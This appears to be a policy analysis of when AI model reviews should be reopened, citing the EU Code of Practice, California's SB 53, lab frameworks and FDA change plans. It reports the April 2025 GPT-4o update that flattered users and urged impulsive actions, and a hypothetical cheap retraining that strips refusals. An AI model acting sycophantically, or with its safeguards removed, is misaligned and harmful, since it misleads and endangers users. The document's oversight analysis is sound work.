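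Buchan is probably right that lawyers can't review a system continuously. But a learning system could change materially without anyone noticing unless someone keeps testing it. The workable arrangement is to measure the system continuously, mostly with software, and have lawyers review it again when the measurements change enough.

### Four reasons to reopen the review of an AI model

Reviewers of AI models can sort the possible triggers into four kinds.

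| What happens | What to measure | Who notices | How the trigger fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model changes | Abilities, refusals and general behaviour, compared with the last reviewed version | The developer, or whoever retrains a downloaded copy | The tests leave out the thing that changed |
| Its surroundings change, through new tools, new users, a lower price or publication of the weights | What people can now do with the same model | The developer, for its own service; perhaps nobody, for tools that users add | Staff treat the change as a business decision |
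| New evidence appears | Incidents, near misses, outside tests and better test methods | Monitoring staff, researchers and victims | Reviewers never hear of it, or each piece looks too small to matter |
| Time passes | Days since the last full review | Anyone with a calendar | The date comes too late, or the review becomes a formality |

Price is the easiest of these to overlook. If the developer cut Model A's price from $5 to 50 cents per million tokens, a user with the same budget could afford ten times as many tokens, enough to add about 6 points to the model's score on the hazardous test, even with the same weights, tools and filters. The staff who set prices would probably not think to tell the safety team.

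New evidence can also show that an old review was wrong, even if the model and its use haven't changed. Britain's AI Security Institute found that a larger token budget let models complete hacking tasks about seven times as long. This gave anyone who had relied on a small budget a reason to re-review models they had already cleared.

A fixed period is crude, but it limits how long a mistake can last. Six months between reviews is a long time in this field, since a leading lab releasing a model every 49 days would put out nearly four in that time.

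### An update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It praised absurd business ideas, and OpenAI said it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

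OpenAI explained in early May that the update had done well in automated evaluations and that the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the update because the evaluation and user results were good.

The cause was a combination of small changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI had made better use of user feedback, the model's memory of earlier chats and fresher data. One change added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this had weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. People often like flattery, so a sycophantic model could easily do well in a trial that measured whether users preferred the new version.

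This was a routine update to a product that kept the same name and did the same jobs. A reviewer applying Buchan's test beforehand would probably have classed it with the lighter drone. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would not have stopped it either, since flattery isn't among the severe harms it covers. Yet the model's use had changed as well as its behaviour. OpenAI said that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year before, which made the fault more dangerous.

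OpenAI's quick reversal limited the harm. Even so, a similar fault in Model A lasting three days would affect the answers to up to 300 million requests. OpenAI promised to treat such problems as reasons to block a launch even when the numbers look good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. Both promises seem right, because a person who talks to the model for an hour may notice a fault that no one thought to measure.

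### What the European code requires

The AI Office's Code of Practice has the fullest set of re-review triggers now in use for AI models. A developer that follows it sends the office a report explaining why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold, so the developer writes down some of its own triggers before release.

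The developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the explanation. The code's examples cover all the kinds of trigger in the table except elapsed time:

- the model's abilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed, for instance through further training, extra tools or more computing per answer
- people use the model differently, or have built it into different products
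- a serious incident or a near miss has occurred, involving this model or a similar one
- better test methods have appeared, or the original tests no longer seem to predict real behaviour

If a developer makes a deliberate change that triggers an update, it must complete a full new assessment before putting the change on the market. If the trigger is something it discovers, such as an incident, it must complete the update "within a reasonable amount of time". For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable model will replace it as the developer's most capable within a month, or it qualifies as similarly safe to a model that has already had a full assessment.

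The code limits the work of reassessment in two ways. A new assessment can reuse any part of the previous one that still applies. Between full assessments, the developer runs lighter tests, which can be automated, at points it sets by time, computing, user access or similar measures. The GPT-4o update came before the code, but it would have counted as a change in the model's tendencies if someone had measured that change.

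The main weakness is that the developer decides whether a change is material. The AI Office receives each updated report within five business days, with a list of what changed and why, so it can question those updates. It will have much more trouble spotting a report that a developer should have updated but didn't.

### When a customer becomes a provider

Customers who retrain a model may also have duties. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used for the original training. The code limits the new provider's documentation duties to the modification.

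If Model A took 2 × 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, a customer would become a provider by using more than about 6.7 × 10^25 operations. If a processor does 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour, that much computing would cost about $140 million.

The team that retrained Model A spent $20,000, about one seven-thousandth as much, but raised the model's score on the hazardous test from 5% to 42%. The Commission's test would therefore miss nearly every dangerous modification anyone is likely to make.

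If a customer can't find out or estimate how much computing the original training took, the guidelines use a fixed limit instead. For models with systemic risk, this is a third of 10^25 operations. For Model A, that limit is 20 times lower than the one for a customer who knows or can estimate the original figure. Reaching it would cost about $7 million, which is still far more than it costs to remove refusals.

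The test is still practical because anyone can apply it before starting work, and a law firm that fine-tunes a model on its contracts doesn't have to write a report for the EU. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the limit at first. The test makes sense for deciding who has to do the paperwork, as long as nobody treats it as a measure of danger. The original developer should still count opening a fine-tuning service as a change to its own model's surroundings, regardless of its customers' obligations.

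### California and the companies' own frameworks

California's SB 53 requires a company to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. An analysis for the California Legislature described the report as due before deployment, but the enacted law also allows a company to publish it at the time of deployment, which gives outsiders no time to object beforehand.

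The law does not define "substantially modified". Large developers must instead explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a model qualifies. This lets the criteria change as the technology does, but a company can choose criteria that few of its updates will meet. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in these frameworks among California's early choices in applying the law. California could usefully ask each developer for a numerical threshold, such as a rise of 5 points on a named benchmark.

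The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) concentrates on companies that train the largest models. Its findings acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may later pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. That could matter a good deal once small companies can retrain a large model cheaply.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is more specific than the California law about changes in deployment. It covers a significant change in how the company offers an existing model if the change means the earlier reports on abilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. Its examples are enabling fine-tuning, releasing weights and adding significant new features. It also covers small updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability, although the company can learn of such a gain only by testing.

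Two older policies set numerical thresholds for accumulated change. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training compute adjusted for better methods, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since rewritten their policies. Counting accumulated improvements is still a good idea, because it can trigger a review even when no single update is large.

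### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer that wants to make a significant change to an approved medical device must normally apply again to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This requirement suits hip implants better than software that improves every few months. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application.

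The FDA's guidance for AI software divides the plan into three parts. First, the manufacturer describes the specific changes it expects to make. It then sets out a protocol for each change, covering the data, the retraining, the tests, the results the new version must achieve, and how the manufacturer will deliver the update and inform users. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how the changes might affect one another.

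Suppose a company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from new makes of scanner. Each new version could go to hospitals straight away, but only if it found at least 95% of the collapsed lungs in a set of images that the company had kept out of training. The company would have to apply again if it wanted the software to look for tumours too, since the changes in a plan must keep the device within its intended use.

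Model A has no intended use in this sense, so its developer can't promise to stay within one. A plan could still limit how the developer changes the model. It might allow monthly retraining to improve style, accuracy and languages, but exclude new tools and new training data on dangerous subjects. The European code already requires developers to describe how they intend to develop a model over the next six months. To turn that description into a plan, developers would have to add tests and pass marks, and get someone else to agree to them.

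The GPT-4o update could have passed under a plan like this, because OpenAI's tests didn't check for the fault. OpenAI's separate changes also worked badly together, which is why the third part of the FDA's plan is worth copying. Model A's plan should require testing the finished version as well as each change, and it should let a tester stop an update by describing a worrying conversation, even if every score is good.

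### False alarms and slow drift

Reviewing every update before release would be impractical. If Model A's developer updated the model monthly and each update needed a 30-day review, the outside team would be reviewing all year. Users would also get each update, including repairs to faulty filters, a month late. The developer should therefore be able to release an urgent repair first and have it reviewed afterwards.

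Measuring a trigger imprecisely also leads to unnecessary reviews. Suppose a rise of more than 5 points on the hazardous test reopens the review, and the team uses different random questions for each version so that nobody can train on them. The score will sometimes rise that much by chance. The table assumes a true score of 55%, monthly updates and $50 of computing per question, the price of 10 million tokens.

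| Questions per version | Chance of a false alarm at each update | False alarms per year | Computing cost per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24% | About 3 | $5,000 |
| 400 | 8% | About 1 | $20,000 |
| 1,600 | 0.2% | About 1 in 36 years | $80,000 |

With 100 questions, the team would also miss a real 10-point rise about a quarter of the time. The longest test costs nearly $1 million a year, which a company with 100 million requests a day can afford. It probably also costs less than three unnecessary reviews and the delays they cause.

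Small changes that add up are a separate danger, and a more accurate test won't catch them if the team compares each version only with the one before. If each monthly update added one real point, Model A would gain 9 points in nine months, but this comparison would hardly ever set off the trigger. The team should compare each version with the last one that had a full review. The trigger would then probably go off in about the fifth or sixth month.

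### Which rules reopen the review of Model A

Suppose Model A's developer sells in Europe and California, follows the European code and has adopted the wording of OpenAI's framework. The table shows how the rules would probably apply to its four planned steps.

| Month and change | European code | California's SB 53 | OpenAI's framework | Commission's test for modifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: hosted release | Full assessment and report | Transparency report for a new model | Full review of a new frontier model | Does not apply |
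| 2: fine-tuning service | Probably a new assessment before launch, since customers can now change the model's abilities | Probably nothing, because the developer's own model is the same | Review, if the earlier reports no longer fit; fine-tuning is a named example | Only for a customer who spends about $140 million |
| 5: browser and email | New assessment before launch; extra tools are a named example | Unclear, and depends on the developer's own definition | Review, if the earlier reports no longer fit and the tools count as a significant new feature | Does not apply |
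| 9: published weights | Probably a new assessment, since the filters no longer protect the model | Probably nothing, because the weights are the same | Review, if the earlier reports no longer fit; releasing weights is a named example | The same limit, but the developer can't see who exceeds it |

The California column shows the problem with a trigger based only on changes to the model. Publishing the weights is irreversible but doesn't change the model, so the law would be less likely to require a report for it than for a large update in month 4 that the developer could undo in a day.

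The six-month rule in the European code would add little here. If the developer updated its report in months 2 and 5, the next periodic update would not be due until month 11. The rule would matter more for a developer that made many small changes to its model and decided that none of them was material.

### A set of triggers for Model A

The outside team's agreement with the developer can fill some of these gaps. The team could propose the following triggers before month 0.

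| Trigger | What follows | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any update to the model | Automated tests before release, including long conversations and a test for flattery; human testers can object | These checks are cheap enough to repeat every time, and people may notice what the tests omit |
| A rise of more than 5 points on the hazardous test since the last full review | Full review before release | Catches both a sudden jump and slow drift |
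| Any change to the filters | A new 3,000-request test, before release or, for an urgent repair, straight after it | The approval depends on the filters |
| Fine-tuning, a new tool or a new group of users | Review of that change before launch | The same model can do more, or reach people the team did not consider |
| A price below 75 cents per million tokens | Repeat of the hazardous test with the larger budget | At that price, the same money buys about 5 more points |
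| A successful bypass, serious incident or near miss, in Model A or a similar model | Reviewers decide within five working days whether to reopen the case | Someone has to be responsible for deciding |
| Six months since the last full review | Full review, or the approval lapses | Works even if nobody has noticed a problem |
| Publication of the weights | Full review, with no approval unless the team gives it | The developer can't reverse it |

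The numbers are debatable, but the team and the developer should agree on some before either knows which updates will require a new review. The team should also be able to reopen a review on its own initiative, as Norwegian and Swedish weapons reviewers can, and to see the test results behind any decision not to reopen one. Otherwise the developer would control both the evidence and the decision to review again.

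Under this scheme, the fine-tuning service in month 2 would need a limited review of perhaps 15 working days. The team could combine its review of the browser and email tools in month 5 with the full review due in month 6. Publication in month 9 would require another full review. Counting the one before release, the team would do three full reviews and one limited review. At 30 days for each full review and about three weeks for the limited one, the nine-month plan would involve roughly 110 days of review. This is a heavy load, though much lighter than reviewing every update.

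Another review may still be worth doing after a model's weights are published if a new fine-tuning method or tool appears. The review can't restrict downloaded copies, but it could warn the people who have to defend against misuse. It would also give the developer better evidence for deciding whether to publish the weights of its next model.
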